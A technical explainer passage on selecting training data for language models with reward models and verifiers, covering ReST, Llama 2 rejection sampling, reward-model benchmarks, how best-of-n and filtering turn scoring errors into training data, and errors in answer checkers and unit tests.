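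ReST, the method ReST-EM is named after, uses a threshold instead of a ranking. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) tested it on machine translation, not chat, in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*. In the Grow step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1. In the Improve step, the researchers fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on the smaller set that remains. On one dataset, they raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 in five steps. Sampling takes a lot of compute, and several Improve steps make fuller use of each batch. The improved model then writes the samples for the next Grow step.

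ReST applies one threshold to all source sentences instead of selecting per prompt. This assumes that a score of 0.9 means the same for a short, simple sentence as for a long, difficult one. If simple sentences tend to score higher, each increase in the threshold removes more of the difficult ones from the training set. The assumption is more plausible for translation, where the task is always the same, than for chat prompts. Singh and colleagues present ReST-EM as a simplified version of ReST. With an answer check, every score is 0 or 1, so raising the threshold between those values would not change which responses are selected.

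On German-to-English translation, ReST raised the average reward (here out of 100) from 70.9 after supervised training to 77.8 with one Grow step and 83.1 with two. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as a single Grow step. PPO's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues take the drop as a sign that PPO may have exploited the reward model.

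Human raters scored every version of ReST above the supervised model, but they ranked the versions in a different order from the reward model. They gave the highest scores to versions with one Grow step, even though a second step raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translations move away from those of the original model. They suggest collecting human judgements of the latest outputs between Grow steps and using them to update the reward model.

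### Skills lost between rounds

Meta updated its reward models as it trained Llama 2-Chat. Before each new round, annotators compared responses from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly when the chat model's outputs change. An answer key doesn't need these updates, because the correct answer to a problem stays the same as the model changes.

*Llama 2* describes five successive versions of the chat model, V1 to V5. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. After that, it applied PPO to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. In each round, Meta sampled several responses to every prompt from the latest model, scored them with the best available reward model, and kept the highest-scoring one. It sampled only from the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected responses.

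Dong and colleagues also trained a smaller model on a larger one's selected responses. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, reached an average reward of 0.74 when trained on responses from LLaMA-7B, compared with 0.21 when trained on its own. Singh and colleagues similarly found that a small model learned more from a larger model's accepted solutions than from its own.

At first, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before. The models improved in general, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta noticed this by reading outputs, not from a measured score, and treats it as a case of forgetting. Selection alone can make a skill disappear, because the best of the latest model's poems goes into the training set even if none of them rhymes well, and the better poems from earlier rounds are no longer included. *Llama 2* also mentions starting each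 new version from the base model, in which case skills could carry over only through the training data.

Meta responded by adding the top-scoring samples from all earlier rounds, including those used for V1 and V2. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. The remedy works only for skills that appear in earlier samples the reward model scores highly enough to keep.

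It is hard to say how much of Llama 2-Chat's overall progress came from rejection sampling, because the latest version was also trained with PPO, and Meta improved the reward models and collected new prompts along the way. After V3, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons, on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons.

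### Choosing a reward model

Many reward models are now free to download, so developers often choose among them instead of training their own. Benchmark accuracy is an obvious basis for choosing, provided that it predicts the quality of the responses the model selects.

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The top model in the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1 out of 100 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

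To test whether these scores predict how well a reward model selects responses, the researchers had an open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other test sets. Each of 113 reward models picked its highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the researchers measured the quality of the picks. The correlation of 0.87 mentioned earlier comes from this test and means that benchmark scores accounted for about three quarters of the variation in pick quality between reward models. But the reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The benchmark is a weaker guide to choosing between two good models whose scores differ by a point or two.

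Only one of the seven test sets, AlpacaEval 2, resembles ordinary chat. It uses a language-model judge to compare replies to general requests. The part of *RewardBench 2* closest to ordinary chat, Focus, tests whether reward models recognise good, on-topic replies. Focus scores correlated less with the quality of the picks, which the researchers attribute to the test sets not directly measuring this skill.

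*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to yield worse language models after training on their reward signal. *RewardBench 2* raises the possibility that developers had tuned their reward models to the first benchmark, because outside developers' models held their ranking less well from the first benchmark to the second than the researchers' own models did.

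Using a reward model from the same family as the language model matters more for PPO training than for selecting responses. *RewardBench 2* also reports training Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using each of 17 reward models. Reward models that shared Tulu's lineage and had learned from similar prompts gave similarly good results across benchmark scores from about 50 to 68. Those built on Llama 3.1 Instruct did much worse, and even the high scorers among them often failed to improve the language model. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so sharing a pretrained model was not enough. In best-of-16 selection, benchmark scores remained a good guide despite such differences.

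A likely reason is that in best-of-n selection, the reward model only has to rank what an unchanged model writes, while PPO keeps moving the language model towards whatever scores well. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning resembles best-of-n selection, but many rounds are closer to PPO. The best-of-16 experiment involved no fine-tuning on the selected responses, so it doesn't show whether lineage begins to matter after several rounds. Meta built its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model because of a separate concern, that a reward model without the chat model's knowledge might favour hallucinations (made-up claims).

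### A ranking on every prompt

A reward model yields a training example for every prompt because one response always scores highest, whereas a programmatic verifier may reject all the samples. The cat poem that scored −0.2 may be poor, but if it is better than the one that scored −2.4, training on it can help the model write better candidates for the next round. However, the supervised loss gives it the same weight as a good poem.

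A reward model can also rank responses that are all acceptable. An answer check treats a clear proof and a rambling one the same if both reach the right result, and *Zephyrus-R1* needed extra rules to choose among successful attempts. A reward model can pick the more tactful of two honest messages to a flatmate without a hand-written rule for tact.

The reward model is also least reliable on these fine distinctions. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of helpfulness comparisons where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7%, barely above chance, where they rated the difference negligible or were unsure. People also agree less with one another on such pairs, so part of the shortfall is due to there being no clear preference to learn. A reward model can thus be useful for avoiding bad replies even if it can't reliably find the best of several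 good ones.

When several answers are equally good, ranking them introduces an unjustified preference. *RewardBench 2* includes a set of questions called Ties to measure this. One asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2 on Ties, compared with 98.4 on Focus. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of language-model judges, leaves out Ties because its judges must choose a single best response.

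Even a tiny difference in score matters under best-of-n selection. If a reward model always scores "red" slightly above "green", the training set will contain "red" whenever both appear among the samples, and fine-tuning will make the other colours rarer. Filtering with an answer key that lists all seven colours would preserve their proportions in the samples.

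## How the selection rule turns scoring errors into training data

A checker that accepts wrong solutions and a reward model that overrates poor replies both put bad examples into the training set. The number of bad examples depends on both the scorer and the selection rule. Filtering judges each sample separately, so drawing more samples for a given prompt adds good and bad examples in the same proportion. Best-of-n selection keeps only the highest-scoring sample, so each extra sample is another chance for an overrated one to be selected.

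Most research on this question concerns test time, when a system returns the selected output to a user rather than adding it to training data. The arithmetic of selection is the same when choosing training data, but these results don't measure what a model learns from the selected outputs.

### Filtering on a single prompt

Let p be the probability that a sample is correct. The checker accepts a correct sample with probability t, its true-positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability f, its false-positive rate in Gupta and Joshi's sense. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability tp, and both incorrect and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Precision is the correct share of everything accepted:

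precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of samples n does not appear in the formula, so drawing 64 samples instead of 4 yields 16 times as many accepted solutions on average, with the same expected mix of right and wrong ones. The pass rate has a large effect on that mix, as seen in three problems of different difficulty scored by a checker with t = 0.9 and f = 0.02.

| Problem | Chance of a correct sample (p) | Share of samples accepted | Precision |
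|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 54.8% | 98.5% |
| Medium | 5% | 6.4% | 70% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 2.4% | 18% |

The checker is equally accurate in all three rows. On the hard problem, 199 of every 200 samples are wrong, so a 2% error rate lets through about four wrong solutions for every correct one the model writes.

If the checker rejects correct solutions at random, false negatives affect precision only through the ratio f/t. Halving t to 0.45 lowers precision from 70% to 54% on the medium problem, but only from 98.5% to 97% on the easy one. If f halves as well, precision stays the same, but developers need twice as many samples to collect the same number of solutions. False negatives that follow a pattern do further harm that the formula doesn't capture. For example, a checker that can't read "thirty-nine" rejects every solution that gives its answer in words, so the training set contains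 none.

The formula also covers reasoning-level false positives if "correct" means that the reasoning is valid. If the answer key accepts every valid solution, t is 1 and, among attempts without valid reasoning, f is the share that still reach the right answer.

The ratio f/t also determines whether adding more judge calls helps. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared one call to a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight language models with a majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio f/t therefore got slightly worse, and the share of problems for which the system submitted a correct answer barely changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra calls mostly repeated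 the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 points.

### More samples bring in harder prompts

Although n does not affect precision on a single prompt, it can affect the precision of a whole training set because it changes which prompts contribute solutions. Suppose there are 100 problems of each kind in the table, and developers keep one randomly chosen accepted solution per problem. If s is the share of samples the checker accepts, a problem yields at least one accepted solution with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Iyengar proves that the chance of keeping a correct solution is this probability times the precision.

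| | n = 4 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from easy problems | 96 | 100 |
| Examples from medium problems | 23 | 88 |
| Examples from hard problems | 9 | 55 |
| Correct examples | 113 | 170 |
| Wrong examples | 16 | 72 |
| Precision of the set | 88% | 70% |

The larger sample produces 57 more correct examples and 56 more wrong ones. Whether this improves the model depends on how much a correct solution to a harder problem helps compared with how much a wrong solution harms. As n grows further, every problem eventually contributes one example, and the set's precision approaches the plain average of the three rates, 62%.

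If developers kept every accepted solution, precision would be about 93% at any n, because easy problems would supply 86% of the data and their many correct solutions would dilute the false positives from hard problems. Removing duplicates, as RFT does, or capping the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does, reduces this dilution, so a more balanced training set is also likely to be less accurate.

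*Mining or Synthesis?* proves that late-accepted solutions are more likely to be false positives, and the same numbers show why. For a problem picked at random from the 300, a first sample that passes is correct 93% of the time. If the first 31 samples fail and the 32nd passes, the 32nd is correct only 40% of the time. The checker applies the same test to both samples, but 31 failures are strong evidence that the problem is hard.

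Real problem sets are often just as uneven in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% solve rate on 128 competition problems. At its per-problem solve rates, ten tries at each problem would be expected to produce a correct solution to only 61% of them, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. If every problem were equally hard, the figure would be 96%.

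Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the consequences of scoring errors for code. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the checker and much larger test suites to determine which programs were really correct. They assumed that a system keeps sampling until a program passes the original tests, then submits that program.

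With unlimited attempts, the accuracy of such a system can't exceed the precision of the tests, averaged over tasks. Precision was lower for weaker models. For several of them, even the programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could match GPT-4o's accuracy. The share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts, because most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model. The model solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so the programs accepted later came from the harder ones.

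Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, even with no penalty for computing time. This result depends on the size of the false-positive penalty, which they do not estimate for any real use. The false positives were also less readable than the correct programs and broke requested naming conventions more often, so training on them could teach poor style as well as bugs. Stroebl and colleagues expect weak models with imperfect tests to produce training sets too poor for a competitive reasoning model, but they did not test this by fine-tuning.

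Stroebl and colleagues' finding about weaker models concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar's analysis of the same samples measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which on HumanEval is 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The two results are compatible because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right more often, so more of them pass, but it writes far fewer wrong programs. If p rises from 10% to 90%, f can rise from 1.5% to 31% and precision still improves, from about 88% to 97% when t is 1. In expert iteration, developers who measure f on the first model's samples may underestimate it for later, stronger models.

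### A rare flaw under best-of-n

Suppose 1% of a chat model's replies contain a flaw, and the reward model always scores flawed replies above the rest. A milder version of the emoji problem in Dong and colleagues' early experiment might have this effect. Best-of-n selection then picks a flawed reply whenever at least one of the n candidates has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 3.9% of prompts at n = 4, 14.9% at n = 16 and 47.4% at n = 64.

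If a filter with the same blind spot accepts every flawed reply and 60% of the others, flawed replies make up 1.7% of the accepted ones at any n. On a hard prompt where only 1% of the other replies pass, half of the accepted ones are flawed. Flawed replies therefore dominate after filtering on prompts where few others pass, whereas under best-of-n they dominate on every prompt once n is large enough.

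Repeating the selection widens the difference. Assume that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the distribution of the selected replies exactly. After one round of best-of-4 selection, the model produces the flaw 3.9% of the time. Choosing the best of four replies from this new model is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the original, and a third round is equivalent to the best of 64. Three rounds thus raise the flaw's rate from 1% to 47.4%. Under the same assumption, a second round of filtering with a correctness check changes nothing, because every output of the new model already passes. The false positives remain, but their share on that prompt does not grow. Real fine-tuning never copies the selected data this exactly, and the flaw spreads in this way only if the model can learn to produce it.

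### When errors cancel the gain

Most reward-model errors are less extreme than a flaw that always gets the top score. We can treat a score as the sum of a reply's true quality and an error. A high-scoring reply probably has both above-average quality and an error that raised its score, so selecting high-scoring replies selects for both.

If quality and error are independent, follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and have equal variances, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality. A selected reply that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than an ordinary reply. For any variances, this share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. It does not depend on n, so stronger selection keeps improving the replies, but their quality rises less than their scores.

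The table compares a perfect scorer, a scorer with Gaussian errors of this kind, and one that is perfect except for the 1% flaw. It gives the average quality of the selected reply in standard deviations above an ordinary reply, assuming flawed replies are of average quality.

| n | Perfect scorer | Gaussian errors | Rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
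| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 2.00 | 0.22 |

Given a random pair of replies, the scorer with the rare flaw would rank the better one higher 99% of the time, compared with 75% for the scorer with Gaussian errors. It also selects better replies than the Gaussian scorer at n = 4 and n = 16, but worse ones at n = 64, and at n = 256 its gain has almost disappeared. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to the errors that affect selection when n is large.

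*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare, but much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

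The theorem considers replies that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the selected replies falls back to the average of all replies, because an extremely high score almost always comes from an extreme error. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected replies grows without bound.

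To find out whether real reward models have heavy-tailed or light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 outputs of Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none extreme enough to produce the heavy-tailed effect, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Both models are from 2023, and later ones may differ.

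Even with light-tailed errors, selection can stop improving quality if the size of the errors depends on quality. In an example from the same work, a scorer is exact for very good and very bad replies but makes large Gaussian errors on replies within one standard deviation of the average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to mediocre replies because only those can receive a large error. Kwa and colleagues state that the average quality of the selected replies approaches zero, the overall average, as selection gets stronger. A direct calculation puts the limit at one standard deviation above average, since the best of the mediocre replies need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why experiments with reward models have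 found true quality falling as optimization gets stronger, even though the scores appear light-tailed.

### How far selection moves the model

The distance between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones indicates how much weight a selection rule gives to the scorer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence used in the derivation of ReST-EM measures this distance. Filtering makes each accepted output 1/s times as probable as before, where s is again the share of outputs the checker accepts, so the divergence is log(1/s).

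For best-of-n, let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output wins only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

when no two outputs tie, and less when some do. The divergence is at most 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.18 for n = 64.

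The filter in the first table moves the model by 0.60 on the easy problem, slightly less than best-of-4 selection, and by 3.71 on the hard problem, about as far as best-of-110 selection. Under filtering, the distance depends on the problem and does not increase with more samples. Best-of-n moves the model equally far on every prompt if there are no ties, and the distance grows with n. A large distance is harmless if the scorer is right, but it means the model's original probabilities do little to offset the scorer's mistakes.

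One could therefore limit the distance. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, which equals 1/s for filtering. This is 1.8 on the easy problem and 41 on the hard one, so plain filtering would exceed a limit of 10 on the hard problem. The paper's procedure stays within the limit by sometimes accepting a sample that the checker rejects.

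Mukherjee and colleagues compare this procedure with the best that a perfect checker could do under the same limit. As the limit loosens, the shortfall first grows, because a perfect checker would gain more from the change. It may then shrink if t − f is large enough. It levels off once the procedure accepts only what the checker approves, because loosening the limit further has no effect.

### Ranking the accepted solutions

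Many pipelines, including the one for *Zephyrus-R1*, first filter the samples and then choose among the accepted ones by a second score. This second step is best-of-n selection, so the number of samples matters again.

On the medium problem, 70% of accepted solutions are correct, so choosing among them at random keeps precision at 70% for any n. If the second score instead favors short solutions, and the accepted wrong solutions are always the shortest because they skip steps, the developers keep a wrong solution whenever one passes the check. Precision is then 68% with 4 samples, 48% with 32 and 9% with 128. Even on the easy problem, it falls from 98.5% to 77% with 32 samples.

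This is the worst case, and a second score can equally favour correct solutions. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide computing time between problems, reports that correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it tested. That supports preferring shorter samples in general, but the comparison covers all incorrect samples, and the few incorrect samples that pass a check may be unusually short.

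Filtering before ranking can still be better than ranking alone. *T1* (2025) combines a tool-based check with a scoring model to select answers from small language models. It includes a proof for a simplified case in which a generator gives one of two answers with equal probability. For any n of at least 2, best-of-n selection returns the right answer more often as the scorer gets better at rejecting the wrong one. The filter removes some wrong candidates before ranking, but the ones it fails to detect remain.

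### The scorer's full error curve

Developers can turn a reward model, or a judge that gives numerical scores, into a filter by setting a threshold. The values of t and f depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises both. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve ends at (1, 1), where the filter accepts everything, and for most scorers it begins at (0, 0), where the filter accepts nothing. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that this curve and the value of p fully determine the accuracy of both selection rules on a given prompt.

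Filtering uses one point on the curve, and its accuracy is the precision at that point. The accuracy of best-of-n depends on the whole curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫ ψ(f)ⁿ⁻¹ df, with ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f))

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and ψ(f) is the probability that a random sample scores below the threshold whose false-positive rate is f. The subtracted term is the probability that the selected sample is wrong. Each of the n samples is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong sample is selected if the other n − 1 all score lower.

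As the threshold or n rises, the two rules approach the same accuracy. If the curve starts at (0, 0) with slope k, that limit is

kp / (kp + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula with k in place of t/f, so for large n, accuracy depends only on how reliable the scorer is at the very top of its range. If some correct outputs score higher than any wrong output, accuracy approaches 100%. If wrong outputs with a rare flaw get the highest scores, k is 0 and accuracy falls towards zero. Dorner and colleagues also show that best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if some band of high scores contains a smaller share of correct outputs than a band below it.

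When the curve has no such band, filtering is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. This is a reason to turn a score with that kind of curve into a filter, though someone then has to choose the threshold.

Testing best-of-n with few samples can't show what its accuracy will approach as n grows. Accuracy at small n depends mostly on how the scorer ranks ordinary samples, while at large n it depends on the few highest-scoring ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that whatever accuracy one observes up to some n, another scorer could match it as closely as one likes and still approach either 0% or 100% as n increases. In their tests on GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters judged them. The two judges gave the same accuracy with few samples but clearly different accuracies with more. The scorers in the table above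 show a reversal between n = 16 and n = 64.

Iyengar reaches a similar result for top-score selection. Its accuracy on a prompt approaches the share of correct outputs at the top of the score range, and that share varies by task. In his tests of Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, which was lower than the accuracy of a single call to a judge.

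The curve can also shift when the model that writes the answers changes. Iyengar found that, for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he reset each threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the pattern disappeared. A method such as ReST, which applies score thresholds over several rounds, may therefore need to recalibrate them as the model improves. Developers can't adjust pass-or-fail tests this way.

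Dorner and colleagues extend the result to online RL with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest. If training maximises this reward minus a penalty for divergence from the starting model, the best possible model approaches the filtered distribution, including its share of false positives, as the penalty shrinks towards zero. With no penalty, any mixture of accepted outputs earns the full reward, even one made up entirely of false positives.

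## Errors of answer checkers and unit tests

The rates t and f measure how often a checker accepts correct and incorrect outputs, but checkers with the same rates can make errors for very different reasons. An error may come from the answer key, the step that extracts the answer from an output, the comparison with the key, or the choice of tests. Even when all of these work, an output can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

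| Origin of the error | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete reference | The question asks for two values and the key has only one | Errors in both directions |
| Failed extraction | The output ends in "thirty-nine" and the program looks for digits | Correct work fails |
| Unrecognised equivalent | The output has 12/36 and the key has 1/3 | Correct work fails |
| Missing test | A program is too slow for some inputs, and no test uses one of them | Wrong work passes |
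| Unchecked reasoning | Two sign errors cancel | Wrong work passes |

An answer checker rejects an output unless its rules match it to the key. Gaps in those rules mostly cause false negatives, because a correct answer can be written in many ways and the checker rejects any form the programmer did not provide for, while a wrong answer seldom matches the key by chance. A test suite accepts a program unless it fails a test, so gaps in the suite mostly cause false positives, in which a program passes despite a bug that no test exposes.

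### Wrong and incomplete references

If the answer key is wrong for a problem, the checker rejects correct solutions and accepts those that match the wrong answer. Every solution it accepts for that problem is therefore wrong, even if it compares answers accurately.

An incomplete answer key is harder to notice. *Mining or Synthesis?* includes a problem in which a is the integer part of √2 and b is the decimal part, and the task is to find both a and 1/b. The key contains only √2 + 1, the value of 1/b. When a Llama model made 16 attempts, the checker accepted solutions whose final answer was only 2.414, a rounded value of 1/b. One accepted solution calculated 1/0.414 as 2.42, continued with unrelated words and then gave 2.414.

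Gupta and Joshi collect estimates of how common bad references are. Errors affect about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. One study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL problems, which ask for a database query. In the same study, 16.4% of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form.

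A wrong reference answer lets a wrong solution into the training set only if the model produces the same wrong answer, which becomes more likely with more attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* tested this by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0. The model found solutions matching a false 0 at a rate of 4.3% with two attempts per problem and 28.1% with 16. Zero is easy to match, and a model would rarely match a random misprint such as 3,917. A reference answer that repeats a common mistake, however, would let many wrong solutions through.

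### Correct answers that a checker cannot match

Developers often ask the model to put its final answer in a marked box so the checker can find it. If the model leaves out the box or writes a sentence inside it, the checker may compare the wrong text. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

After an answer checker finds the answer in a solution, it still has to recognise equal values written in different forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3. The paper studies online RL, but a filter with the same checker would drop the same solution.

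*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers for this kind of error. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their values, for instance by adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Each rewrite equals the original by construction, so every rejection is a false negative and nobody has to judge individual cases. Two of the checkers were configurations of the Math-Verify library, one that reads LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting formulas, and one that reads plain expressions.

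| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Rewrites that got a verdict | Share of failures due to spaces and punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 100% | 50.3% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 87.3% | 17.5% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 74.1% |

Many of these failures had little to do with mathematics. The default version of Math-Verify rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only spaces or punctuation, and adding a full stop to an expression that it accepted could make it reject the expression. The library's two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The three-stage checker failed only on answers that it could not parse, but a pipeline that counts a crash as a rejection loses those solutions too.

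The four percentages are not strictly comparable, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it seemed intended to handle. The reference answers also included 2,000 artificial ones, and acceptance on the real ones alone ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%. The figures also do not predict how many correct solutions a filter would wrongly reject, because models produce some rewrites more often than others.

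On real model outputs in mathematics, rule-based checkers do better than the lower figures in the table suggest. Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, with a precision of at least 99%. On general science questions, the checkers accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. For MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. That comparison covers final answers only, so a solution whose errors cancel counts as correct.

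A much higher figure, 38.5%, comes from an analysis of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. It is the share of those answers that were correct, whereas a false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. Similar checkers can produce both figures. For example, if a model is right 86% of the time, and the checker rejects all its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones, about 39% of the rejected answers are correct.

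When a checker rejects a correct solution in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, another sample can replace it only if the checker can parse that sample's answer. Attempts at the same problem tend to give answers in the same form, so the checker may reject those too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among checker failures on eight outputs to the same prompt, although prompt difficulty may explain part of it. The lost examples can also cluster in particular topics. The default version of Math-Verify rejected 37.5% of Xin's rewritten set answers, so filtering with it could leave problems about sets underrepresented.

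Answer checkers accept some wrong answers. The most obvious case is a multiple-choice question, where a guess often matches the key. Checkers can also accept wrong answers when their numerical tolerance is too loose. The three-stage checker in the audit allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct value was 10,000 or more. For example, it would accept 10,001 for a counting problem whose answer is 10,000. Across all sizes, it accepted 16.0% of answers that were off by one.

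### Programs that pass thin tests

A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected output. Passing a suite of tests shows only that the program works on the tested inputs.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a problem in which a program must add up the path lengths from every node of a tree to the root. A naive program walks the path from each node separately. In random trees these paths are short, so the program finishes quickly. If the tree is one long chain, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the program exceeds the time limit. Adding more random trees to the tests would hardly help, because a large random tree is almost never a chain.

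Widely used datasets have such gaps. He and colleagues state that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. In CodeContests, another set of competition problems, 46% of the passing programs give the right result but are too slow for the human-written tests. The share of wrong programs was probably lower on the introductory APPS problems that Singh and colleagues used for ReST-EM, but the 60% figure makes it more plausible that weak tests contributed to the fall in test accuracy after the first round.

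To build stronger tests, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write small inputs directly and write programs to generate larger ones. For the hardest tests, GPT-4o described flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search, and then wrote generators for inputs on which those solutions would fail. The researchers took the expected outputs from human-written solutions and kept an output only if two of these solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems.

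They compared these tests with those in TACO, an older dataset, on 1,253 problems. Models wrote ten programs for each problem, and the competition sites' official tests or judging systems supplied the true verdicts. The table gives the precision of the tests by difficulty level, where level 1 is for beginners and level 7 is for national olympiads.

| Author of the programs | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
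|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99.2% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 82.4% |

The choice of tests hardly matters on beginners' problems. On the hardest problems, fewer than one in five of the 7B model's programs that passed TACO's tests were correct. Precision falls with difficulty partly because correct programs become rarer, as the precision formula implies. The same tests have much higher precision on GPT-4o's programs because more of those programs are correct. The 7B model's figures for the hardest level are the least certain in the table, because they are probably based on few correct programs.

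HardTests had no such advantage on human-written programs. On a separate set of 800 problems, its average precision was 79.1%, compared with 81.5% for TACO. He et al. suggest that less skilled programmers more often write programs that work but are too slow, which large tests catch. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of people's.

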